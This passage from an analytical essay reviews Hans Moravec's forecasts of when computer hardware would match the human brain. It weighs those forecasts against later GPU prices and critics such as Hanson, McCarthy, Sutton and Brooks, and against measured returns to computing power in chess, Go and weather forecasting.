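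### Thirty years of forecasts

The 1998 date was the latest of several. In 2004 Moravec looked back over his earlier attempts.

| When he made the forecast | Brain's operations per second | Machine | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | After about ten years of work |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | In about 20 years |
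| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The 1974 figure came from comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. Moravec had noticed that the cost of a transistor was falling a hundredfold each decade, from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, so the number of transistors a dollar could buy was doubling every 18 months. He thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build the machine in ten years. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he argued that the computers used for AI were up to a million times too slow and that ten years could close the gap. He suggested that his proposed system might achieve human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

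Moravec's third forecast put parity later than his first, and most of the difference came from assuming a cheaper computer. A $10,000 computer reaches a given level of power much later than a billion-dollar one. Nobody funded an Apollo-scale AI project, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he kept basing his forecasts on cheaper machines.

The last two forecasts have nearly the same date even though the second requires ten times the operations for a tenth of the price, or a hundred times as much computing per dollar. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and 13 if it doubles every two years. Moravec explains that new data from the 1990s showed prices falling faster than he had assumed, which offset the higher requirement.

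By 2009 Moravec had noticed a slowdown. Grace quotes him as writing that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990, that a home computer had about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. As she notes, this forecast is later than the 1998 paper's, but it matches the 2029 to 2039 range implied by his 1999 Scientific American article, which allowed 30 or 40 years. The yearly doubling had not lasted, since home computers had improved a hundredfold in the twelve years since 1997, a doubling about every 22 months.

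### Whether he predicted AI for 2010

Some critics attribute a much earlier and more obviously failed forecast to Moravec. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues against predicting AI from facts about biology. He presents part of the argument as an imaginary conversation, in which Moravec arrives in 1988 and announces that his book *Mind Children* projects strong AI, meaning AI with general human-level abilities, for "2010 or thereabouts".

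Paul Christiano replied in the comments on LessWrong, the discussion site where the dialogue appeared, that this was probably a misreading. He quoted what he took to be its source, a passage in which Moravec assumes that the rate of improvement continues and asks when computers will reach 10 trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain at the time. He expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to get there before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to do so by 2030. Both dates are for hardware, and Christiano thought the surrounding text put AI's transformative effects somewhere between them, with wide error bars.

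Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, skimmed *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) and found a prediction that personal computers would have human-equivalent power within 40 years, and a suggestion that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50. He also passed on another reader's note that page 68 has the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. The publisher's description of the book includes the same 40-year forecast.

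Moravec's next statement on the subject, *The Universal Robot* (1991), is consistent with this reading. It still estimates the brain at 10 trillion operations per second and describes four generations of robots. The first, in 2000 to 2010, has about the brain power of a reptile and follows fixed programs. The second, in the 2010s, learns from reward and punishment, and the third, in the 2020s, rehearses tasks in simulation. Only the fourth, in 2030 to 2040, reasons as people do. It is very unlikely that Moravec expected strong AI by 2010 when he wrote in 1988, then moved the date back two decades without saying so.

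Responding to the criticism, Yudkowsky said that Moravec may have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998, as the earlier prediction came to look less likely. That is possible, but the passage Christiano quoted is from the 1988 book itself. In that book, Moravec appears to have forecast a sufficiently powerful supercomputer by 2010 and human-level machines around 2028. The 1976 essay would have been a better example for Yudkowsky, because it did suggest that human equivalence might come in the 1980s. His wider case against the method does not depend on which date the book gave.

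The quoted passage gives a price of $1,000 by 2030, while Moravec recalled in 2004 a price of $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. A drop from $10 million to $1,000 is a factor of 10,000, so the price would have to halve 13.3 times in 20 years, or once every 18 months. At that rate, a $10,000 machine would arrive in about 2025, so the two prices are consistent.

### Supercomputers and graphics cards

Supercomputers reached the predicted speeds ahead of schedule. In his 1988 book, Moravec predicted that a $10 million machine would perform 10 trillion operations per second by 2010. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech had such a machine by 2004, when it connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L passed the higher figure of 10¹⁴, reaching about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer test, which times the solution of a large set of linear equations. This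 was within the time that both Moravec and Bostrom had allowed in 1998.

Checking the forecast for cheap machines is harder, because manufacturers no longer describe computers in MIPS. Grace converts the units with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to past computers in 2008:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89.

For 100 million MIPS, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a third of what one FLOP per instruction would give. It describes how the two measures were related in the machines of its time. No fixed conversion between them exists, because the share of instructions that do arithmetic depends on the program. Grace thinks rough comparability is precise enough, because a factor of ten corresponds to only four years of progress at the rate she assumed.

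She estimated in 2015 that renting one FLOP/s for an hour cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars. The hardware for a brain of Moravec's size therefore cost

3 × 10¹³ × 10⁻¹³ = $3 an hour,

which is less than most human workers earn in rich countries. If Moravec's estimate, the conversion and the prices were all about right, she wrote, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Nobody was in one, so at least one of the conditions was false. But that does not tell us which. With the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for simulating individual spikes, the hardware would have cost $100,000 an hour, and the lack of a revolution in 2015 would be no surprise.

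Her date is earlier than Moravec's because she chose a different price. A computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, so she expected somebody to build an AI once the hardware fell to that price. She found Moravec's threshold of $1,000 hard to understand. A computer that matched a brain at that price, working 40 hours a week for a few years, would cost 16 cents an hour and earn several hundred times as much. Her economic objection seems right to me, and it makes the date in his 1998 paper about a decade too late on his own assumptions.

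Moravec's own target was still some way off in 2015. At Grace's purchase price of about $3 for a billion FLOP/s, 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s cost $90,000. But prices varied widely with the kind of hardware. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a range of about three cents to $3.30 for a billion FLOP/s on cheap hardware.

Graphics chips, which manufacturers designed to draw images for games, closed the rest of the gap. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090, a card for home computers, in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. American consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1998, so this was a little over $1,000 in the dollars of Moravec's paper. The card has 21,760 arithmetic units, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, at about 2.41 billion ticks a second:

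21,760 × 2 × 2.41 × 10⁹ = 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

At one FLOP per instruction, that matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, at the price he predicted and in the middle of the decade he predicted. Under Grace's conversion, parity came sooner, with Nvidia's RTX 3080, which reached about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020 for $699.

Price and speed both give reasons to discount this success a little. Shops often charged well above the list price for the RTX 5090, and the card needs a computer around it, which adds to the cost. Its quoted speed is a maximum, which it approaches only when thousands of units can do the same operation on different data. Moravec made a similar distinction in 1998, when he credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 MIPS as a general-purpose machine. A graphics card is well suited to detecting edges all over an image, the task behind his retina estimate, but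 it is less clear whether it would suit the rest of the brain's work.

### The slower trend

From the starting points in the table to the RTX 5090, computing power per dollar doubled every 16 to 18 months on average. That average includes the switch from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which can happen only once, and it doesn't show that progress slowed. AI Impacts found that the price of computing had been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer term. At the slower rate, computing power per dollar doubles every three to five years, which is slower than any rate Moravec considered for the electronic era.

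That measurement dates from 2017, but Nvidia's later prices show no sign of a recovery. The RTX 4090, released in October 2022, offered about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,599. More than two years later, the RTX 5090 offered only about 1 or 2 percent more FLOP/s per dollar, or perhaps 8 percent more after inflation. Two expensive cards are too few to establish a trend, and both perform many more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, where the gains have been larger.

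The slowdown matters most if the brain needs more than 10¹⁴ operations per second. With a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years, the date of parity moves from 2025 to between 2035 and 2041 for Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, and to the second half of the century for the 10¹⁸ needed to simulate spikes.

AI Impacts forecast parity by comparing the performance per dollar needed to match a human with the performance per dollar then available, and calculating how long growth would take to close the gap. The group used its higher, communication-based estimate of the brain's performance and assumed that $2.6 million of hardware could replace a person who earns $100 an hour for three years. Its inputs were so uncertain that the calculation put parity anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The group settled on a 30 percent chance that parity had already happened, a 45 percent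 chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would happen later.

### The missing memory

The 1998 paper also has a second requirement, which gets less attention. Moravec thought that a computer matching the brain would need 100 million megabytes of memory, or 10¹⁴ bytes, as well as 100 million MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. It falls short by

10¹⁴ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3,100.

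Buying enough cards to supply the memory would cost over $6 million at list price.

Moravec expected memory to keep up with speed because it always had. The first electronic computers held a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations per second, and the supercomputers of 1990 held a billion bytes and did a billion calculations per second. He explained the pattern with Apple's half-MIPS Macintoshes. The original, with an eighth of a megabyte, seemed fast but could run only small programs, while a later model with four megabytes ran large programs intolerably slowly. Buyers weighed whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory, which kept the ratio near one megabyte per MIPS.

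The graphics card has about one megabyte for every 3,000 MIPS, if an instruction counts as a FLOP. Moravec had allowed for such exceptions and named video processors among the machines with many MIPS per megabyte. But he expected a humanlike robot to follow the usual ratio, since it would have to work at human speed. He was too optimistic about memory in ordinary computers as well. In 2000 he predicted that 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, would be standard within five years, but most home computers in 2005 had a gigabyte or less.

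Disk storage comes much closer to the target. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimates that the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes and that disks of that capacity cost $300 to $3,000. The upper estimate equals Moravec's figure, which assumes one useful byte per synapse, though nobody has established this. But a processor takes far longer to fetch data from a disk than from its own memory, so disks would be adequate only if the machine needed a small part of its knowledge at any moment. The brain's synapses both store information and take part in the computation. Even at the low end of the range, a machine that had to keep everything in fast memory would need more than 300 of the cards.

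## The claim that AI progress follows hardware

A $2,000 graphics card as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain matters for AI only if programs improve when researchers get faster computers. As evidence that they do, Moravec compares the abilities of AI programs up to 1998 with the speeds of the computers that ran them.

### The evidence from history

Moravec begins with thirty years of machine vision, in which each tenfold increase in computer speed let programs do a harder task in real time.

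| MIPS | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Follow a complex grey patch, as smart bombs and cruise missiles do |
| 100 | Follow a road, as the self-driving van Navlab did on long trips |
| 1,000 | Form a rough three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last two rows are partly projections, since a single AI program had only about 500 MIPS in 1998. Programs could already find objects in a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take less than four seconds. Faster hardware would make such a program useful, but people had already written it on slow machines. The vision record therefore shows how much speed known methods need, but it is weaker evidence that new methods appear as machines get faster.

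Reading and speech recognition are better evidence for that, because the programs changed. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything that way. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe any English speaker using a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits, but it had also learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. Fast machines made it practical to learn from that much speech, but the program also depended on people collecting the recordings.

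Moravec thought that AI had also stalled when its hardware did, which would make the pattern more convincing. From 1960 to 1990, he writes, computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers. Then funding tightened, the number of research groups grew, and researchers used nearly all of the gain to get cheaper computers for more people rather than faster ones. A machine of roughly 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of that decade and $1,000 by 1990.

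After 1990 the computing power available to a program doubled about once a year, and machines began to recognise speech, translate languages and drive across the country. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed almost five years.

The freeze is some evidence for the claim, but AI made some progress during it. In his 1976 essay, Moravec himself praised Mathlab, a program developed over ten years at MIT that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people trained in them. We also can't use the timing to separate the effect of faster processors from that of larger memories, more data and a bigger computer industry, because they all arrived in the same years.

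Moravec compares the rest of AI with computer chess, which belonged to the same field in the same decades but escaped the freeze in computing power. The prestige of chess led IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel to lend programmers their best machines. In 1977 a Northwestern University program won the Minnesota Open on a computer about twenty times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. In Moravec's chart, chess programs' ratings rise from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences a machine could explore grew ten-million-fold.

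Chess was the one prominent field of AI with fast hardware, and it did well, as we would expect if slow hardware was holding back the rest. But chess had other advantages. Sponsorship attracted talented programmers and chip designers as well as machines, and looking further ahead is an obvious way to use extra speed. Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas and a growing store of openings and endings. Two programs on the same hardware could also differ enormously. In 1958 IBM had a chess program by Alex Bernstein and a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, both running on the IBM 704. Bernstein's played "atrociously", while Samuel's learned how to score positions and beat the Connecticut champion.

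### Hanson's questions

In March 1998 Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If it was the largest machine anyone in AI could use, Moravec still had to show that this machine had also stayed at 1 MIPS.

Moravec replied that only a few exceptional fields had had access to supercomputers. All the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, and most of the handful that existed were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Special-purpose parallel computers such as the Connection Machine had proved too awkward to help much. He had sometimes run learning programs on a few dozen workstations over the holidays, but he couldn't routinely control a robot that way because the machines' other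 users complained about the slowdown.

Moravec agreed that concentrating the equipment would help, up to a point. Taking the computers from 99 percent of AI sites and giving them to the remaining 1 percent would multiply the computing power at each remaining site by a hundred, an advantage of about seven years. But he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic the plan would still be worthwhile, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the sites leaves each site with ten times as much as before. He asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan, but Moravec never gave a clear answer.

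Hanson also questioned the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because they thought processing speed limited progress there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge that somebody would have to encode. If they were right, there was no reason to expect faster processors to improve their programs.

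Moravec answered that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether the claim that AI progress follows hardware might fail when it comes to acquiring that knowledge.

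Moravec didn't answer this directly, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear with "100 Teraops dumped on a few researchers overnight". A hundred teraops is 10¹⁴ operations per second, his estimate for the brain. So he accepted that hardware at parity would not immediately produce human-level AI, and that the software had to develop while the hardware was improving. He added that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

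### The toy model

Four days later Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline computer with its support, so 1,000 researchers with computers cost $200 million a year. A computer's power is proportional to its cost, and the cost of a given amount of power halves every year. At that rate, the baseline computer reaches the power needed for full AI in year 20. Moravec considered dismissing some researchers and giving the rest bigger computers so that they would reach that power sooner.

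He says that with 500 researchers, the savings double each one's computing power and full AI arrives in year 19. But the savings would triple it. Dismissing 500 people saves $50 million in salaries and $50 million in computers, which gives each of the other 500 an extra $200,000 for computing on top of the $100,000 their computers already cost.

| Researchers | Power of each computer, Moravec | Year of full AI, Moravec | Power on the full budget | Year on the full budget |
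|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 199 | 12.4 |

Moravec's figures are right if the computer budget stays at $100 million and the money saved on salaries goes unspent. The correction increases the small teams' advantage by up to a year and a half.

A bigger problem is the model's assumption about discovery. A thousand researchers working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, while ten researchers working for 14 years put in 140. If full AI requires the same discoveries in both cases, each of the ten must make discoveries 143 times as fast as each of the thousand, with computers that are only 100 times as powerful. Moravec adds the condition that the smaller teams "can pull the accelerated load", but he did not believe ten people could. He thought many contributions depended on luck, which in turn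 depended on "having enough lottery tickets". He had also told Hanson that extra computing power would probably speed up research by less than the increase in power.

Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any amount of computing power. The best research plan could be worked out from this formula, the number of trials needed and the expected improvement in hardware. He noted that if each added researcher contributed as much as the last, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

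A simple version shows how much depends on the formula. Suppose each researcher's rate of discovery is proportional to the power of his or her computer, and that 1,000 researchers would finish in year 20. Ten researchers on the full budget would then make discoveries

10 × 199 ÷ 1,000 = 1.99 times as fast

as the original thousand. Since power doubles every year, working twice as fast saves only one year, and they finish in year 19. They have computers powerful enough for full AI in year 12, but spend more than six further years working out how to program them. If the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of computing power, the ten work at about a seventh of the original team's speed and finish around year 26.

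Hanson's question matters more than the error in the budget. Moravec derives his dates for the smaller teams from the hardware trend alone, because he assumes the discoveries will be ready whenever the hardware is. The history he cites does not establish the production function.

### Ideas or machines

McCarthy believed that computers were already fast enough in the 1970s and that only discoveries were missing. In slides for a talk on human-level AI, he said that neither the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed nor bigger neural networks would be enough. He thought fundamental new ideas were probably necessary, so human-level AI might take five years or five hundred.

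McCarthy's view is hard to test against Moravec's. A program that fails on a slow machine and succeeds on a fast one doesn't refute McCarthy, because a better program might have succeeded on the slow one. His answer about neural networks looks much too confident now that very large ones can hold a conversation and write software. But their success leaves open how little computing power a better method would need.

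Moravec's best reply was that new ideas themselves depend on fast computers. In the 1970s he was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera. The program needed several minutes to process each picture, and he often had to run it on tens of pictures to see whether a change had helped, so a test often took hours. Many promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so tests would have taken days or weeks, and he could not reasonably try them. He argued that with more computing power, researchers could compare crude solutions by experiment and learn from the results. He compared this with flight, where enough engine power got inefficient aeroplanes into the air and engineers did most of their refining afterwards.

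This explains how faster machines could lead to better software, and it fits the experience of anyone who has waited overnight for a result. But it doesn't show how much faster researchers would have new ideas. A researcher who can run a hundred times as many experiments still has to think of them and understand the results, and will probably try the most promising ones first.

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence who also reviewed the paper, took a position between the two. He wrote that speed was necessary but so was the right structure, and that nobody knew how to represent complex knowledge or common sense. Japan's Fifth Generation project had already emphasised speed, and little had come of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. Its brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, whereas AI's computers had been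 about a hundred million times too weak. The comparison makes it plausible that early AI's computers were too weak for human-level intelligence, but it does not show that a large enough brain or computer is sufficient for it. Bostrom noted in 1998 that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people but no comparable language.

Bostrom nevertheless expected the software to follow, for a reason that did not depend on extrapolating from AI's past. He thought researchers would copy the principles of the brain and let the machine learn the rest. They would need powerful hardware, a few learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply. The starting structure was the main worry, because if evolution had built a separate and complicated circuit for every mental ability, copying them all might take a very long time.

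Bostrom argued that evolution probably had not built much specialized circuitry into the human cortex. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and humans evolved their intellectual advantage quickly, which left little time to add elaborate new circuits. This evidence suggested that neuroscientists needed to discover only a modest amount, and Bostrom guessed that they might discover it by 2012.

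Bostrom agreed with Moravec about the freeze, and concluded that AI's failures in the 1970s and 1980s were no evidence against later success, because the hardware had been far too weak. This answers an objection to the forecast but doesn't support the forecast itself. In 2005, after a supercomputer had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second, he added a postscript reporting no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50 percent.

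Moravec was closer to the truth about learning than about where the learning rule would come from. In 1998 he wrote that backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the connections in an artificial neural network, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that the brain does not learn that way. Researchers later used backpropagation to train networks with many billions of connections, without needing a replacement from neuroscience.

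### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known later version of the hardware argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He claims that general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective in 70 years of AI research, "and by a large margin", and attributes this to the falling price of computing. A researcher's computing power is nearly constant over one project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a system that relies on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one.

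Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" discusses chess, speech recognition and computer vision, which Moravec also used as examples. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in the 1970s, some teams built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to teams using statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton says that Go followed the same pattern as chess twenty years later, and that vision researchers replaced their hand-designed features with networks that learn their own.

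Sutton's claim is narrower than Moravec's and, I think, more defensible. He says that some methods can keep using more computation while others cannot, not that AI as a whole improves at the pace of hardware. His claim also answers part of Hanson's objection about knowledge. If a machine can learn what it needs to know, faster computers help with problems that seem limited by knowledge. But Sutton chose his examples in hindsight, from fields where search and learning had succeeded. He doesn't discuss fields where people applied a lot of computation and got little, or say how much improvement a given increase in computation should bring.

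The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. The networks that label images are convolutional. People designed them to apply the same small detectors all over the picture, so that they can recognise an object wherever it appears. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, plan its training and label its examples. Networks still lack some useful knowledge. One mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error that no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

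Brooks also attacked the economic premise. Some computer architects reported that the time for a single chip's computing power to double had grown from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks. He wanted people to compare the total cost of each solution, including human work and energy.

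Brooks's examples of human design are correct, but they weaken Sutton's argument less than he supposed. Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few things researchers still build into modern vision networks. The two disagree mainly about whether it matters that people now design methods of learning rather than writing down what they know. It matters for Moravec's forecast because a method of learning, unlike a list of facts, can keep producing better results as hardware gets faster. Brooks's economic point is more serious. If computing stops getting cheaper, Sutton's explanation no longer applies, and researchers can get more computing power only by spending more.

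Sutton is less sure than many people that the success of large language models vindicates his argument. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of human writing. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested that such learning could start from a language model, and noted that models trained further with rewards had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is mostly working out consequences, while a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He allowed that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it always had been.

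In another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. They improved enormously by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite, and he expects their dependence on it to hold them back. He also said that researchers still need clever algorithms, provided that they scale with computation, and that his essay doesn't imply otherwise.

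Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70. His worry about the internet is close to the one Hanson raised in 1998. Faster chips let a model learn more from existing human writing without increasing the supply of it.

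## What ten times more computing buys in games and simulation

Hanson asked Moravec for a formula relating computing power to the rate of successful research. The performance of finished systems with a given amount of computing power is easier to measure. Thompson, Ge and Manso measured it for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope is the average gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

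### Five fields

| Field | Data | Measure of computing power | Gain per tenfold increase | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs, 1957 to 2019 | Positions examined per second | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | FLOP/s | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 observations from the US weather agency, NOAA | FLOP/s of the agency's computers | 0.33 °F less error | 94% |
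| Protein structure | 5 systems | Total operations | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 groups of BP wells | FLOP/s of BP's computers | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The chess data come from books, tournament reports and old newspapers, and begin with Bernstein's program for the IBM 704. The programs' ratings are based on games against people until 2006 and on the World Computer Chess Championship afterward. For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out ratings from each human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones. NOAA's forecast error is the average difference between predicted and actual daily high and low temperatures. For forecasts three days ahead, it fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power is about the same, and computing power explains 73 to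 92 percent of the variation.

The other two data sets are thinner. The protein scores come from CASP, a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers by contestants and found usable figures for computing power in only five. For the oil data, they planned to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate jumped between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next.

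Thompson and colleagues describe these logarithmic returns as an exponential increase in computing power for a linear improvement in results. This is plausible given how chess programs search. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. A similar problem arises in weather models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. Forecasters would like boxes one kilometre wide with more detailed physics, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. On the fitted line, that would cut the three-day error by about 1.1 °F.

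A program with ten times its opponent's computing power has a lead of 242 Elo points, which by the Elo formula means it should score about 80 percent against that opponent. A gain of 1,000 points needs 1000/242 = 4.13 tenfold increases, or about 13,600 times the computing power. If computing power doubled every year, as Moravec assumed in his exchange with Hanson, that would take nearly 14 years. At the slower rate that AI Impacts measured in 2017, a tenfold fall in price every 10 to 16 years, a programmer with a fixed budget would have to wait 41 to 66 years. Thompson and colleagues worry about the end of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips, because once computing stops getting cheaper, each further gain of 242 points costs ten times as much as the last.

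They also fit power laws, the form economists usually use, in which output is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent. The exponents range from 0.02 to 0.11, compared with 0.25 to 0.4 for physical capital in national economies. The comparison doesn't mean much for chess and Go, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the exponent but not the result of any game.

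### What else was improving

The shares in the last column don't show that computing power caused the gains, because any two things that rise steadily for decades will be closely correlated. In the weather data, the calendar year alone accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so the fit can hardly separate the effect of faster computers from the effects of more satellites, better physics or anything else that improved at a steady pace.

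Thompson and colleagues check for this by comparing changes. If computing power really drives performance, an unusually large jump in one should go with an unusually large jump in the other. The results are mixed:

- In chess, the gain per tenfold increase drops from 242 points to 93, with a margin of error that includes zero.
- In Go, it drops only from 246 to 209.
- BP's gain halves, from 43 percentage points to 22.
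- For weather, the effect remains clear three days ahead, at 0.21 °F, but the estimates for four to seven days are too uncertain to tell from zero.

The paper points out that the test is strict, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. But at 93 Elo points per tenfold increase, a gain of 1,000 points would need more than 50 billion times the computing power, instead of 13,600 times.

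The oil result is the least believable of the five. New wells get harder to find as companies use up the easy sites, and the paper puts this effect at 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, or 5.3 orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the estimates imply that computing raised BP's success rate by 5.3 × 43 = 228 percentage points while depletion lowered it by 21 × 14 = 294, even though a success rate can only range from 0 to 100%. The regression found two large trends that largely cancel, and it provides little basis for estimating the size of either.

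The protein result combines the effects of computing power and better methods. The five systems include both versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which also used new methods. The computing power of the first version is a guess, set at four times that of a similar program. Thompson and colleagues report an experiment that comes closer to separating the two effects. The group behind Rosetta@home, which uses volunteers' computers, ran the same software with increasing amounts of computation. According to the paper's text, each tenfold increase improved the results by 3 to 8 percent. But the accompanying regression gives gains of 0.003 to 0.008 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. If the regression is right, computing power alone accounts for about a tenth of the 6.7 points, or less.

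Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power. In chess, where the measure is positions per second, it also reflects how efficient the program's code is. It understates the computing power used by programs that examine fewer positions but do more computation on each.

They still argue that more computing power causes better performance, with two arguments that don't depend on the statistics. The first is that engineers have tested this directly. Before NOAA buys a computer twice as fast, its forecasters can run a one-hour calculation for two hours on the old computer to see whether the forecast improves, and the results go into the request for funds. The second is that the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power. If it had not helped, they could have kept the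 savings as hardware got cheaper.

Both arguments make it very likely that more computing power improves results, but neither supports the particular numbers. NOAA's test would justify a purchase whether the gain was a third of a degree or a tenth. The spending argument is weaker for chess after 1997, as the paper concedes, because the cost of the machines fell once Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. Programs kept improving anyway, partly because later ones play much better on the same hardware.

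### One program against itself

Chess programmers isolate the effect of computing power by playing a program against a copy of itself that searches one ply deeper or has twice as much time.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, did this first with his chess machine Belle. In 1982 he reported an average gain of 246 Elo points per ply for searches of three to eight plies, with no sign of a decline. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the later studies. Four other programs gained between 195 and 232 points per ply. Two experiments varied time or speed instead of depth, and found gains of 156 and 109 points per doubling. These results seemed to show that deeper search kept improving play at the same rate. Each extra ply typically took programs of that time five or six times the computation, so 200 points per ply comes to roughly 260 to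 290 per tenfold increase, close to the figure from the historical data.

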